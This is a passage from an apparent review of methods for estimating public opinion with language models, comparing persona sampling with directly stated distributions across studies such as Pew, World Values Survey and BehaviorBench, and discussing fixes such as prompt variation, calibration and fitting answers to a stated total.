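The figure of 0.437 measures the distance between the two procedures' estimates, not the error of either one, because no humans answered these scenarios. Özkan calls the spread of the stated distributions "realistic", but this experiment has no human data to compare it with. The two procedures' errors must add up to at least 0.437, because the distance between two estimates can't exceed the sum of their distances from the truth. Either the personas or the stated distributions could account for all of that error, or both could contribute.

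On the Pew data, Jang and colleagues report a distance of 0.507 between the distributions pooled from Qwen3 8B's personas and those the model stated directly. The pooled distributions were 0.465 from Pew's results and the stated ones 0.240, so the personas produced the larger error. The same may well be true of the Turkish scenarios, but only answers from Turkish people could confirm it.

A separate experiment by Özkan does use human answers, from the World Values Survey. His fidelity score is 100 × (1 − total variation distance). Asking the model to state the distribution instead of simulating single answers raised the score by 6.8 to 10.1 points for Qwen3.6-35B, GLM-5.2 and Google's Gemma-4-26B. He reports that the gain for Qwen was statistically significant over repeated runs.

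These gains are error reductions of about 0.07 to 0.10, less than half the 0.24 that Jang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The studies differ in country, questions, prompts and models, so the cause of the smaller gain is unclear. It could be partly because the stated distributions in Turkey were too spread out. Their spread ratios were 1.26 to 1.37, compared with 0.40 to 0.56 for single answers.

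Özkan found the largest difference in the national election mentioned earlier, where the stated distribution was 0.051 from the official result and the pooled votes were 0.454 away. He attributes the stated distribution's accuracy to the model's memory of a well-known result, so this comparison is a poor guide to how the procedures would do on a new question.

### Cases in which sampling matched or beat stated shares

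Direct elicitation doesn't win every comparison. Meister and colleagues also used prompts that named no group, and there some models' lists were more accurate than their percentages:

| Model and questions, no group named | Listed samples | Stated distribution | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, American opinion | 0.372 | 0.427 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4, American opinion | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.381 |
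| Haiku, books | 0.226 | 0.265 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4, books | 0.220 | 0.230 | 0.223 |

These wins mean little, because the lists were never much better than equal shares. Opus and Llama 3 70B also had results where percentages were more accurate than lists, and by larger margins. On books, for instance, Opus had an error of 0.316 with lists and 0.210 with percentages. When the prompt did name a group, GPT-3.5's lists were slightly more accurate than its percentages on books (an error of 0.226 compared with 0.239), but again no better than equal shares.

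Repeated answers also beat stated distributions in Pavlovic and Poesio's study, described earlier, where GPT-3.5 judged offensive texts. Much of that advantage came from texts on which the human annotators were unanimous, so it is weak evidence about divisive opinion questions.

Among the tests with separate personas, the closest thing to a win for sampling came with Llama 3.1 8B in the Pew experiment. When Jang and colleagues varied the wording and the order of the options from one persona to the next, the pooled error fell from 0.436 to 0.276, just below the 0.293 for Llama's stated distributions. With the two Qwen models, the personas' error after the same change was 0.345 and 0.304, well above the 0.241 and 0.240 for stated distributions.

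Llama's personas caught up partly because its stated distributions were the least accurate of the four models'. The choice of procedure therefore depends on two separate abilities, simulating personas and stating distributions, and a model can be weak at either. Testing both on questions with known answers can show whether the usual ranking applies to a small or unusual model.

### Economic games and personality tests

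*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on choices in economic games and on answers to a 50-item personality questionnaire with five-point scales. The game data come from MobLab, an online platform for behavioural experiments, where people decide, for example, how much of a sum to give to another player. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026.

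The researchers pooled a model's predictions for individual people to get a distribution. The scores below therefore measure the accuracy of sampling, but don't compare it with asking the model for the distribution directly. They are mainly useful for seeing how that accuracy changes with the type of model and the information in the prompt.

In one task, the prompt gives a person's demographics and asks for their answer to one questionnaire item. In the other, it gives the person's answers to the other 49 items. The table shows how often the model predicted an individual's answer correctly, and the Wasserstein distance between the pooled predictions and the human answers, in steps on the five-point scale. Randomly resampled human answers had a distance of 0.26 in both tasks, so we can't expect any model to do much better.

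| Model | Demographics only: accuracy | Demographics only: distance | 49 other answers: accuracy | 49 other answers: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 0.88 | 48.0% | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 0.73 | 49.0% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 0.75 | 48.5% | 0.36 |
| Centaur-70B | 24.7% | 0.43 | 36.1% | 0.49 |

Centaur-70B is a 2024 language model further trained on data from psychology experiments. Given only demographics, it predicted individuals' answers less accurately than the general models, but its pooled distribution was much closer to the human one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of all 20 models at predicting individuals in this task, had a pooled distribution twice as far from the human one as Centaur's. Probability theory predicts this pattern when a model always gives the most likely answer, because this matches more individuals but distorts the pooled distribution.

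The ranking reverses when the prompt includes 49 other answers. Demographics explain very little of how someone answers a personality question, so nearly all the variation is among people with the same description, and a model that gives one answer per description loses it. Adding 49 other answers distinguishes people much better, so more of the variation is between descriptions. A model can reproduce that part even if it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Centaur gained accuracy from the extra answers, but its pooled distribution didn't improve.

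Huang and colleagues also calculated spread ratios, averaged over nine tasks, for the seven models that ranked in the top five for either individual predictions or distributions. They report the distance between each model's mean and the human mean in human standard deviations.

| Model | Spread ratio | Error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
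| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

General models reproduced between 53% and 70% of the human standard deviation, and newer versions were no better than older ones. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) reproduced almost the same share. The two Claude models also barely differed from each other in this respect, although the newer one was much closer to the human mean. This suggests that general progress in AI doesn't restore the missing variety by itself.

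Centaur's ratio of 0.93 shows that sampling a language model can produce answers nearly as varied as people's. Despite this variety, its mean was no more accurate than GPT-4.1's. The table includes only one model trained on behavioural data, which is weak evidence for a general claim about such models.

Other results suggest that the training method matters as well as the data. Socrates is a family of models trained on social-science surveys, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. With demographics only, the supervised version based on Llama 3 8B had a distance of 0.55, while the preference-trained one had 0.93, about as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol. The versions based on Qwen 14B had distances of 0.69 and 1.01. When the prompt contained 49 other answers, the preference-trained Qwen version did better than the supervised one,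 at 0.56 compared with 0.69. Preference training did the most harm when the prompt contained the least information about the person, which fits the earlier evidence that it makes answers more uniform.

All models did poorly on games when the prompt contained only the rules. On a scale from 0 to 100, resampled human choices had a Wasserstein distance of 2.0, compared with 16.3 for the best model, a supervised version of Socrates. DeepSeek V3.2, a general model, tied at 16.9 with Centaur, which was trained on human behaviour. Claude Opus 5 had a distance of 26.7 and GPT-5.4 had 31.4. When the prompt included a player's earlier moves, the general model GPT-4.1 did best, with a distance of 6.9 compared with Centaur's 11.1. As with the questionnaire, information about the individual helped the general models more.

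Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 649,000 examples from the same kinds of data. Training improved the models' scores by 46% to 63% for distributions and by 4% to 12% for individual predictions. The people in the test data didn't appear in the training data, but the personality questionnaire and all but one of the games did. The result shows that training can correct a model's distributions for new people on familiar tasks. A researcher with a new question, such as the one about the councillor's address, needs the correction to work on a question nobody has answered yet.

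## Attempts to repair persona sampling

Some projects need individual respondents, not only percentages. For these, researchers have tried to get better answers from models they can't retrain by varying the prompt, describing the personas differently, and asking each persona for percentages instead of one answer. They could also fit the personas' answers to the distribution the model states when asked directly.

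### Varying the prompt

Jang and colleagues call their repair Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after the lead author of the original silicon sampling study. Each persona still answers a question once, but a program picks the form of the prompt at random for every call:

- The options appear in ascending order, descending order or one of two shuffled orders.
- The question is direct, refers to a scale of 1 to 5, or is in the third person.
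- The persona appears in the system message (the standing instructions before a conversation), in the user's message, or in the user's message with a short recap.

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 versions. The method still uses 100 calls per question, so it costs nothing extra. On the 100 Pew questions, it cut GPT-4o's average error from 0.46 to 0.36, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the stated distributions, which had an average error of 0.22.

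Jang and colleagues tested the parts separately on 13 questions that they had picked before seeing any results:

| What varies between calls | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.481 |
| Option order | 0.416 |
| Wording | 0.422 |
| Option order and wording | 0.375 |
| Option order, wording and persona position | 0.374 |

The position of the persona makes no real difference. Superficial changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words lowered the error only slightly, from 0.489 to 0.475, in a separate run. In repeated calls on 20 questions, the full method raised the average entropy of a persona's answers from 9% to 35% of its maximum and lowered the error by 0.112. The superficial changes affected neither the entropy nor the error.

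The lower error doesn't prove that the new answers reflect real opinions. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that almost any added variety brings such concentrated answers closer to a survey result. For example, if a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, shuffling the options spreads its answers evenly, regardless of the persona.

The differences between groups became clearer with varied prompts, whereas noise of this kind should blur them. Democratic and Republican personas gave significantly different answers on 33 of 50 questions, up from 27. On the 25 questions with enough real answers from both parties, the personas' party gap had the right sign 76% of the time, up from 64%, and its correlation with the real gap rose from 0.57 to 0.68. These results are weak evidence against pure noise, because the improvement in sign amounts to three questions, and with only 25 questions, the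 rise in correlation could be due to chance.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether the pooled answers were moving towards equal shares or towards the model's own stated distribution. For Qwen3 8B, the distance between the pooled and stated distributions fell from 0.507 to 0.291, while the new pooled answers were 0.360 from equal shares. This test is weaker than it looks, because adding random answers can produce almost the same pattern. Suppose a model states 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15% for five options, but all its personas choose the third. If half of them switched to random answers, the pooled shares would be 10, 10, 60, 10 and 10%, which is 0.30 from the stated distribution and 0.40 from equal shares.

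It is still unclear why a different order or wording changes an otherwise fixed answer. One possibility is that it reveals how strongly each persona leans. Suppose one persona leans towards yes by 1 nat and another by 4, and the form of the prompt can shift the balance by up to 2 nats either way. With a fixed prompt, both may say yes every time. With varied prompts, only the first says no in some versions. Variation unrelated to opinion could therefore make group differences visible.

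The method also helped when the personas matched the real respondents to each question, cutting GPT-4o's error from 0.482 to 0.394. It is much less promising for yes/no questions. These are average errors for the three small open models, with eight questions in each row:

| Options | Fixed prompt | Varied prompt | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.195 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.239 | 0.231 |
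| 4 | 0.368 | 0.306 | 0.215 |

On questions with two options, variation made the results slightly worse on average, though eight questions are too few to be sure. If the models favour one position in the list, swapping yes and no will pull the result towards 50/50.

The gain also depended on the subject. Among the 100 five-point questions, it was smallest on those about values that divided the public, such as the councillor question. The error on these fell only from 0.504 to 0.448. The gain was largest on questions with more public agreement, where the personas had converged on an answer that few people gave. On the question with an error of 0.874, for example, varying the prompt reduced it to 0.255.

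Open-ended questions have no answer options to shuffle, but rewording them raised the entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, by an average of 0.98 nats across four small models. The comparison did not measure accuracy.

### Describing the personas differently

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues tested whether demographic descriptions help at all by running the same prompts with and without them. They used 31 questions from the World Values Survey and two small open models. Each persona had up to eight attributes of a real American participant, including age, education, income, religion and ethnicity.

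Llama-2-13B matched the participant's own answer 36.6% of the time with the persona description and 37.0% without it. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.8% of the time with the description and 39.1% without it. Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the time. According to the abstract, personas significantly degrade performance in many cases, but neither of these overall differences was statistically significant. The study scored matches with individuals, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions improved the pooled shares.

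Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, measured both. They built personas from 500 members of a Dutch survey panel, using only information from before 2023, and compared the personas' answers with those the same people gave in 2023. The distance in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

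| Information in the prompt | Distance from human shares | Matches with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 47.8% |
| 34 background variables | 0.375 | 50.7% |
| The same, plus a written summary of past answers | 0.338 | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the most relevant past answers word for word | 0.306 | 53.1% |

The largest improvement comes from adding the background variables, but this comparison overstates their benefit. Without a persona, the researchers sent the same prompt 500 times, and a collapsed model would mostly repeat one answer. Any set of differing descriptions could reduce the distance by making the answers more varied. Adding past answers to the personas reduced the distance from 0.375 to 0.306, which is better evidence of a benefit because both conditions used personas. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved by similar amounts.

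More accurate shares didn't make the simulated population more realistic. Jia and colleagues clustered the real people by similarity of their answers, did the same with the personas, and compared the two sets of clusters. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more agreement than chance, GPT-5.4's personas scored 0.000 even with past answers in the prompt. Someone looking for types of voters or customers among these personas would find types that don't match those among the real people.

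*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* built personas from people's values. It took the survey answers behind a well-known map of the world's cultures, which cover topics such as religion, authority and family, and turned each participant's answers into short written statements. It then tested these personas on other questions in ten countries. For most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the national average answer better than demographic personas or a prompt that only named the country. The gains were largest in countries such as Ghana, which are probably underrepresented in the training text. Written statements also worked better than showing the model the same answers as examples.

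The choice of past answers also affects how well personas match human responses. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* compares ways of choosing five attributes for each question in four American and German surveys. Across six open models, prompts with personas produced answer shares closer to the human ones than prompts without, with every selection method. The best methods used the survey data to find attributes that predicted the answer. Asking a language model to choose the attributes worked less well, and small models often chose different ones from run to run.

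The two studies seem to disagree about which questions suit personas. Jia and colleagues found personas most reliable on questions where people's answers vary little. In the comparison of attributes, personas came closer to the human shares than prompts without a persona on questions where people disagreed more, but did worse where people agreed. The scoring may explain part of the conflict, because matching individuals is easy when most of them give the same answer. The choice of attributes may also matter. Five attributes chosen for their link to a divisive question can separate its supporters from its opponents, but on a question with near-consensus they mostly lead the model away from the right answer.

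### When more detail helps

Adding detail to a persona helps when the detail is true of real members of the population and predicts their answers, as the 49 other answers did in the personality questionnaire. In the councillor case, a participant's earlier answers about privacy or access to public records would probably be more useful than their income.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* tests detail from less relevant sources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, read people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys and wrote a persona for each person. For each demographic group, such as men or people aged 30 to 49, the researchers averaged the percentages from 30 personas. These are the average total variation distances across five American surveys:

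| Information in each prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.216 |
| The country | 0.198 |
| The attribute that defines the group | 0.197 |
| A persona that Claude invented for the group | 0.206 |
| A persona based on film reviews | 0.212 |
| A persona based on a shopping history | 0.206 |

The prompt "You are male" did slightly better than any of these richer descriptions. One reason is that Claude had to guess people's demographics from their behaviour, so a persona based on a woman's shopping could be grouped with the men. Assigning personas by people's true demographics reduced these mistakes. For personas based on a Pew survey about gender, it lowered the error on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, from 0.184 to 0.159. The single-attribute prompt still did better, at 0.151.

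Answers from the survey itself were more useful, but only when the personas included many of them. With personas based on 20%, 40% or 60% of the General Social Survey's 60 questions, plus true demographics, the error on the remaining questions was within 0.002 of the error with a single attribute. With 80%, or 48 questions, the error was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for a single attribute, and it was lower in all three random splits of the questions. However, few researchers have 48 answers from each person and still need a model to estimate the other 12. Without the true demographics, the error with 48 questions was 0.163, which was worse than with a single attribute.

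Invented detail is riskier because nothing ties it to the population. The personas that Claude made up did worse than the single attribute on four of the five surveys. Taday Morocho and colleagues describe work by Li and others on simulated elections and opinion polls, where the simulated population matched real outcomes less closely as the model generated more attributes. A model that invents people doesn't invent them in the right proportions, as with the coat-wearers described earlier. Each detail it adds is also likely to be typical of the kind of person it has already described, which makes the people more stereotyped.

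Özkan found a similar loss in his Turkish simulations, where adding backstories lowered the fidelity score by 10 to 11 points. This is equivalent to a rise of 0.10 to 0.11 in total variation distance, about as much as Jang and colleagues gained by varying the prompt. A backstory can make the bus driver more vivid without containing any evidence about her view of the assistant. If the model treats her long shifts or her fondness for her grandchildren as evidence anyway, her answer shifts for no good reason.

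### Percentages from each persona

Even a well-chosen persona leaves much of the disagreement between people unexplained. If people who fit the same persona split 70/30 on a question, a single answer can't show that split. The researcher can instead ask the model what percentage of them would choose each option, then average the percentages over personas.

In a pilot experiment in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B answered Pew questions as 30, 50 or 100 personas per demographic group. Each persona chose one option in the first version and gave a percentage for every option in the second. The averaged percentages were consistently closer to the human shares than the single choices were. When personas chose one option, most of a group often agreed, and many of the other options received no votes. Using more than 30 personas per group brought little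 improvement in either version.

The conditions favoured percentages over single choices. The pilot's personas were based on only one demographic attribute, so they were unlikely to differ much, and the study ran its simulations at temperature 0, so a persona could not give its less likely answer. Single choices might have done better with richer personas or varied prompts, although probability theory still predicts the direction of the result.

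Having each persona return percentages comes close to giving up persona sampling. In the main experiment, the single-attribute condition sent the same prompt 30 times at temperature 0, which should return nearly identical percentages. This amounted to asking the model to state the group's distribution while addressing it as a member of the group. Averaging 30 different personas rarely did better, so much of the gain may come from direct elicitation and little from the personas.

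The average across personas can be accurate even when every persona gives the same answer. If the teacher, the bus driver and all the other personas return 61% yes and 39% no, their average is as good as the distribution the model states when asked directly, but the personas contain no information about who disagrees. A researcher can check for this by comparing the percentages across personas. If they hardly differ on questions where real groups are far apart, one call asking for the overall distribution would have been enough.

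The value personas use option log-probabilities instead of written percentages, but the averaging is the same. Their answers were still less varied than people's, so the researchers added a correction that widens the distribution. Raising the temperature would do this too, but on an ordered scale it also pulls the average answer towards the middle. They therefore multiply each rescaled probability by a second factor:

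new probability of option r ∝ p(r)^(1/T) × exp(β × r),

where r is the option's number on the scale and β is the value that restores the original mean. For an invented five-point example with T = 2, β is about 0.21:

| | Shares for 1 to 5, in % | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 2, 8, 20, 60, 10 | 3.68 | 0.84 |
| Temperature of 2 only | 7, 14, 23, 39, 16 | 3.43 | 1.13 |
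| Temperature of 2, mean restored | 4, 10, 20, 43, 22 | 3.68 | 1.06 |

The researchers chose T for each question from the human answers to the other questions, so the method requires real answers to similar questions but not to the new one. The corrected distributions were about as varied as the human ones. The method keeps the model's mean, so it doesn't fix a mean that is wrong. It also has no effect on a yes/no question, because the mean determines both shares. Widening 80/20 to 60/40, for example, would change the mean.

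### Fitting the answers to a stated total

The distribution a model states directly is often more accurate than the one pooled from its personas' answers, so a researcher can get the stated distribution first and then assign answers to personas to match it. None of the studies above assigns answers this way. In the closest test, by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o stated a distribution and an ordinary program drew answers from it. The test used artificial targets and no personas, so it supports the accuracy of the stated distributions but not the assignment of answers to particular personas.

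Suppose the model's stated estimate in the councillor case is 61% yes, which rounds to six of the ten personas. The researcher also has the model's probability of yes for each persona, from log-probabilities or written percentages. Personas A to F are Democrats and G to J are Republicans.

| Persona | Model's probability of yes | Likelier answer | Yes for the six highest | Odds divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
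| A to F | 0.90 each | yes | yes | 0.75 each |
| G and H | 0.75 each | yes | no | 0.50 each |
| I | 0.60 | yes | no | 0.33 |
| J | 0.375 | no | no | 0.17 |
| Overall share of yes | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Party gap, in points | 28 | 25 | 100 | 38 |

Assigning yes to the six personas with the highest probabilities gives the right total but an unrealistic population, in which every Democrat backs the assistant and every Republican opposes it. To avoid this, the researcher can divide everyone's odds by the same factor, chosen so that the probabilities add up to six. The last column uses a factor of 3, so a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75.

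A program can now draw exactly six yeses while keeping each persona's probability of answering yes. It lays the ten probabilities end to end on a line of length 6, so that A covers 0 to 0.75, B covers 0.75 to 1.5, and so on up to J, which covers 5.83 to 6. It picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, then marks that point and each point one unit after the last. With a start of 0.4, the marks fall at 0.4, 1.4, 2.4, 3.4, 4.4 and 5.4. These land on A, B, D, E, F and H, who answer yes, while C, G, I and J answer no. A different start can give a different set of six.

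If the researcher has only one answer per persona, the program can still correct the total, but its choice of whose answers to change is arbitrary. Nine of these personas would have said yes, so the program would have to change three of those answers at random.

Assigned answers are useful when a project needs plausible individuals and the overall split matters. They can give the agents in a simulated debate their starting positions, so it doesn't begin with nine people against one. A researcher can also use them to test a questionnaire or survey analysis code. Once the program has given the simulated bus driver a position, the researcher can ask her follow-up questions too, but her reasons would justify an answer the program chose, so counting such reasons wouldn't show how common they are among real voters.

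The answers provide no new evidence for the 61%, because the program forces them to match it, however many personas there are.

They don't measure group differences either. In the example, lowering everyone's odds by the same factor widened the party gap from 28 to 38 points without any new information about the parties. The method assumes that the model overstates support by the same factor, in odds, for every kind of person. The researcher could remove that assumption for parties by asking for a separate stated distribution for each party and fitting each group to its own total, but the assumption would remain for age, region and other traits.

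Links between questions raise the same problem. Suppose that 60% of the personas should also say yes when the assistant withholds the councillor's phone number. If their probabilities and the program's starting point are the same as before, the same six personas say yes. With a new starting point, some of them say no. The totals for two questions don't determine how many real people would say yes to both.

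## What a good score for a stated distribution does and does not show

When personas are fitted to a stated total, the results depend on that total. Stated distributions usually had the lower error in the comparisons with human data, but a low error doesn't prove that a model has much information about the public. The model may have spread its percentages evenly on a question that happens to divide people, or repeated a survey result from its training text. Researchers have tested for both problems and checked whether the percentages are consistent with each other and with the model's own answers.

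### Percentages that are too even

Someone who knows nothing about public opinion can always guess equal shares. In the councillor case that means 50/50, which is only 0.08 from the panel's 58/42. If 95% of the panel had sided with the assistant, the same guess would be off by 0.45.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, used entropy to measure how evenly answers were spread across the options, rescaled so that equal shares score 1. On questions from the World Values Survey, human answers averaged 0.766 across 66 countries and regions. The distributions that three open models stated averaged 0.83 to 0.87, while their option log-probabilities averaged 0.17 to 0.51. The stated distributions were therefore too flat, but they were much closer to the human average than the log-probabilities, which were too concentrated.

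This flatness can produce a high score for a country whose people are evenly divided. When Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries and regions by how closely they matched OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The scores below are 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, so higher is better. The last row divides the model's gain over equal shares by the largest possible gain.

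| | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's stated distributions | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Equal shares for all options | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
| Part of the possible gain achieved | 46% | 18% | 7% |

OLMo's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost the same, but giving every answer option an equal share already scores 0.863 for Mongolia. Relative to that baseline, the model's percentages fit Americans' answers far better than Mongolians'.

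The prompt in this test didn't name a country, so the researchers compared the same percentages with all 66 sets of human answers. A high score for Mongolia therefore couldn't show that the model had learned anything about Mongolians in particular. In their earlier study, Liu and colleagues had found similarly high scores for Mongolia and Slovakia with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and suggested that it might have picked up indirect signals from regional media. Flatness is a simpler explanation. There was a hint of this in the same study, where the average of all countries' answers matched Mongolia's better than DeepSeek-R1's percentages did.

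Defenders of direct elicitation can argue that flatness doesn't explain most of the good results. In the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, all five models' stated distributions were more accurate on average than giving every answer an equal share, though not on every set of questions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports the score of equal shares next to the model's. This takes almost no work and would have immediately revealed the problem with the Mongolian result.

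Flat percentages may also be a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose a model's information fits 80% support for the assistant about as well as 30%. An answer of 55% minimizes the expected squared error, even though that information makes 55% itself unlikely. But a reader can't distinguish this 55% from a confident estimate that the public is roughly evenly split.

On ordered scales, flat distributions also have too large a standard deviation, which is why Özkan found spread ratios of 1.26 to 1.37. Raising every share to a power above 1 and rescaling sharpens them, but it can also shift the mean, because the most popular option gains at the expense of the rest. For example, if a model states 10, 12, 18, 25 and 35% for the points of a five-point scale, squaring the shares and rescaling reduces the standard deviation from 1.33 to 1.11 but moves the mean from 3.63 to 4.13.

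In Özkan's data, plain sharpening brought the spread ratio closer to 1 but lowered his 100-point fidelity score by four points. A correction that held the mean fixed brought the ratio down to 1.11 and raised the score by 2.1 points. This correction works like the one for value personas described earlier, except that it narrows the distribution, and it has the same limits.

### Stated percentages and the model's own answer

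In the councillor case, a model might output 61% as the share of the public who say yes, yet answer no when prompted to reply as a typical member of the public. Liu and colleagues checked for such mismatches by comparing the option with the largest stated percentage to the option with the highest log-probability. With prompts that named a country, the two differed on an average of 37% of the World Values Survey questions across the three models. A stated distribution can therefore score well even if its top option isn't the answer the model would give at temperature 0.

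The mismatch between the two top answers doesn't show which is closer to public opinion. To test this, the researchers gave each top answer full credit if it was also the most common human answer, and partial credit if it was nearby on the scale. The log-probabilities scored 0.787 on average and the stated distributions 0.788. Where the two top answers differ, at least one misses the most common human answer, barring ties, so their average miss rate must be at least 19%.

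Stated distributions score better because the model divides the percentages more realistically among the options, and hardly at all because it picks the right winner more often. A researcher who only wants to know which side has more support in the councillor case may therefore gain little from asking for percentages.

Liu and colleagues treat the mismatch as a fault and repair it by mixing the two distributions:

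blend = w × option probabilities + (1 − w) × stated shares.

They choose one weight w for each dataset by minimising the total variation distance between the blend and the stated shares, plus a penalty. The penalty is zero if the model's own top answer also has the largest share in the blend, and otherwise grows with the gap between that answer's share and the largest. A multiplier sets how much the penalty counts.

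Suppose the model's option probabilities are 10% yes and 90% no. With w = 0.4, roughly the median weight in the study, the blend's probability of yes is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.61 ≈ 0.41. Its top answer is now no, which matches the model's own, but the error against the panel rises from 0.03 to 0.17. The same mixing could reduce the error when the stated majority is wrong and the model's own answer is right.

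Across six models and three datasets, mixing raised the average error. Entropy is on the same scale of 0 to 1 as before:

| | Top answer agrees with the model's own | Error against human answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 71.6% | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| Blend | 95.6% | 0.338 | 0.73 |
| Human answers | – | – | 0.75 |

The blend is almost exactly as even as the human distribution but is still less accurate, so it must put too much probability on the wrong options. Matching the human entropy, like having a spread ratio of 1, therefore doesn't show that the probability is on the right options.

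Liu and colleagues still prefer the blend because they score each method by its rate of agreement minus its error, weighted equally. The blend scores 0.618 and the stated distribution 0.428. The blend's agreement is higher by 0.240 and its error by 0.050, so the stated distribution would score higher if agreement counted for less than about a fifth as much as error.

Someone estimating public opinion should ignore whether the model's own answer agrees with the distribution it states. A pollster who dislikes the mayor can still forecast correctly that 61% will vote for him, and nobody would adjust the forecast towards her own vote. The model's own answer matters when the model itself is being studied, for instance when a developer wants to know which views an assistant will express to users in Egypt. It also matters when a program assigns answers to personas and the model then speaks for them.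 If the program has recorded a yes for a bus driver but the model would have answered no, the bus driver's replies to follow-up questions may shift back towards no.

There is one argument that the blend is also more informative about countries. With the blend, Mongolia falls from second place to tenth in OLMo's ranking. To check whether such changes are improvements, Liu and colleagues used BLEnD, a quiz about everyday life in different cultures, and correlated each model's quiz accuracy for a country with its opinion score for that country. The correlation was higher for the blend than for the stated distribution in 10 of 12 combinations of model and quiz format.

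The averages are much closer than this count suggests, at 0.66 for the blend, 0.62 for the stated distribution, and 0.66 for the log-probabilities alone. Only 11 countries, not including Mongolia, appear in both the quiz and the survey. Correct answers about what people eat at a wedding are also weak evidence that a model can estimate what they think about divorce.

### Remembering a published result

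Most tests of stated distributions use surveys from before the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Gong and colleagues, for example, used a 2022 survey whose organisers released the data in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. They think it unlikely that the training text included tables for their demographic groups, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose what the text contained.

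Özkan's Turkish election test, mentioned earlier, shows how much this could matter. He left party preference out of the prompts, so the model had to estimate the votes from people's values. These are the total variation distances from the official result:

| Source of the vote shares | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stated distribution | 0.051 |
| Survey participants' own reports of their vote | 0.095 |
| Pooled votes of the personas | 0.454 |

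The stated distribution was closer to the official result than the participants' reports of their own votes were. An estimate based on values alone is very unlikely to be that accurate. The official result appears in many news articles, so Özkan is probably right that the model reproduced it from its training data.

The same model produced the personas' votes, so it presumably had the same memory, but the memory didn't help. A prompt about one voter's values gives the model little reason to use a national total. If this is generally true, testing on published surveys favours direct elicitation over persona sampling, and stated distributions could lose some of their lead in head-to-head comparisons when the question is new.

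Researchers sometimes try to rule out recall by changing a relevant fact in the prompt and checking whether the estimate changes in a sensible way. Such a change is evidence that the model is reasoning from the prompt only if the researcher also shows that irrelevant changes have little effect. Özkan added a placebo, a change that should have made no difference. On a scale from 1 to 10, the relevant change moved the model's mean answer by 1.13 points and the placebo moved it by 1.49.

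The placebo test doesn't establish recall either. It was very small, with three relevant and two irrelevant changes, and the model's estimates shifted in response to both kinds of change. A model that simply repeated a remembered figure should have given the same estimate each time. The shifts suggest that the prompt's wording affects the estimates for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Another part of the study gives more support for recall, because the model's estimates for subgroups were significantly less accurate than the national result repeated for every subgroup.

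Özkan also found some evidence on the other side, by building characters from five recorded values and having models predict ten attitudes not included in the descriptions. The values improved fidelity by 2.9 and 3.6 points over demographics alone for two models. This gain is small, but the models could not have got it just by repeating one national result for everyone.

Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested recall with figures that nobody had published. He used a question from an American election survey on which people tick every event they have experienced in a list of 13, such as getting married or visiting an emergency room. From the raw data he calculated the shares for three narrow demographic groups, then had two models estimate them. The figures are average errors in percentage points per option:

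| Method | Error for the unpublished groups |
|---|---|
| One direct request for the percentages | 7.47 |
| The better of two ways of asking personas | 7.65 |
| Repeating the published national shares | 7.00 |

Asking the model directly for the distribution gave an error of 6.27 on the published national results for three questions from two surveys, compared with 12.39 for personas who ticked options. For the unpublished groups, this advantage almost disappeared, and neither method was more accurate than copying the national table. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, and this result goes against that interest.

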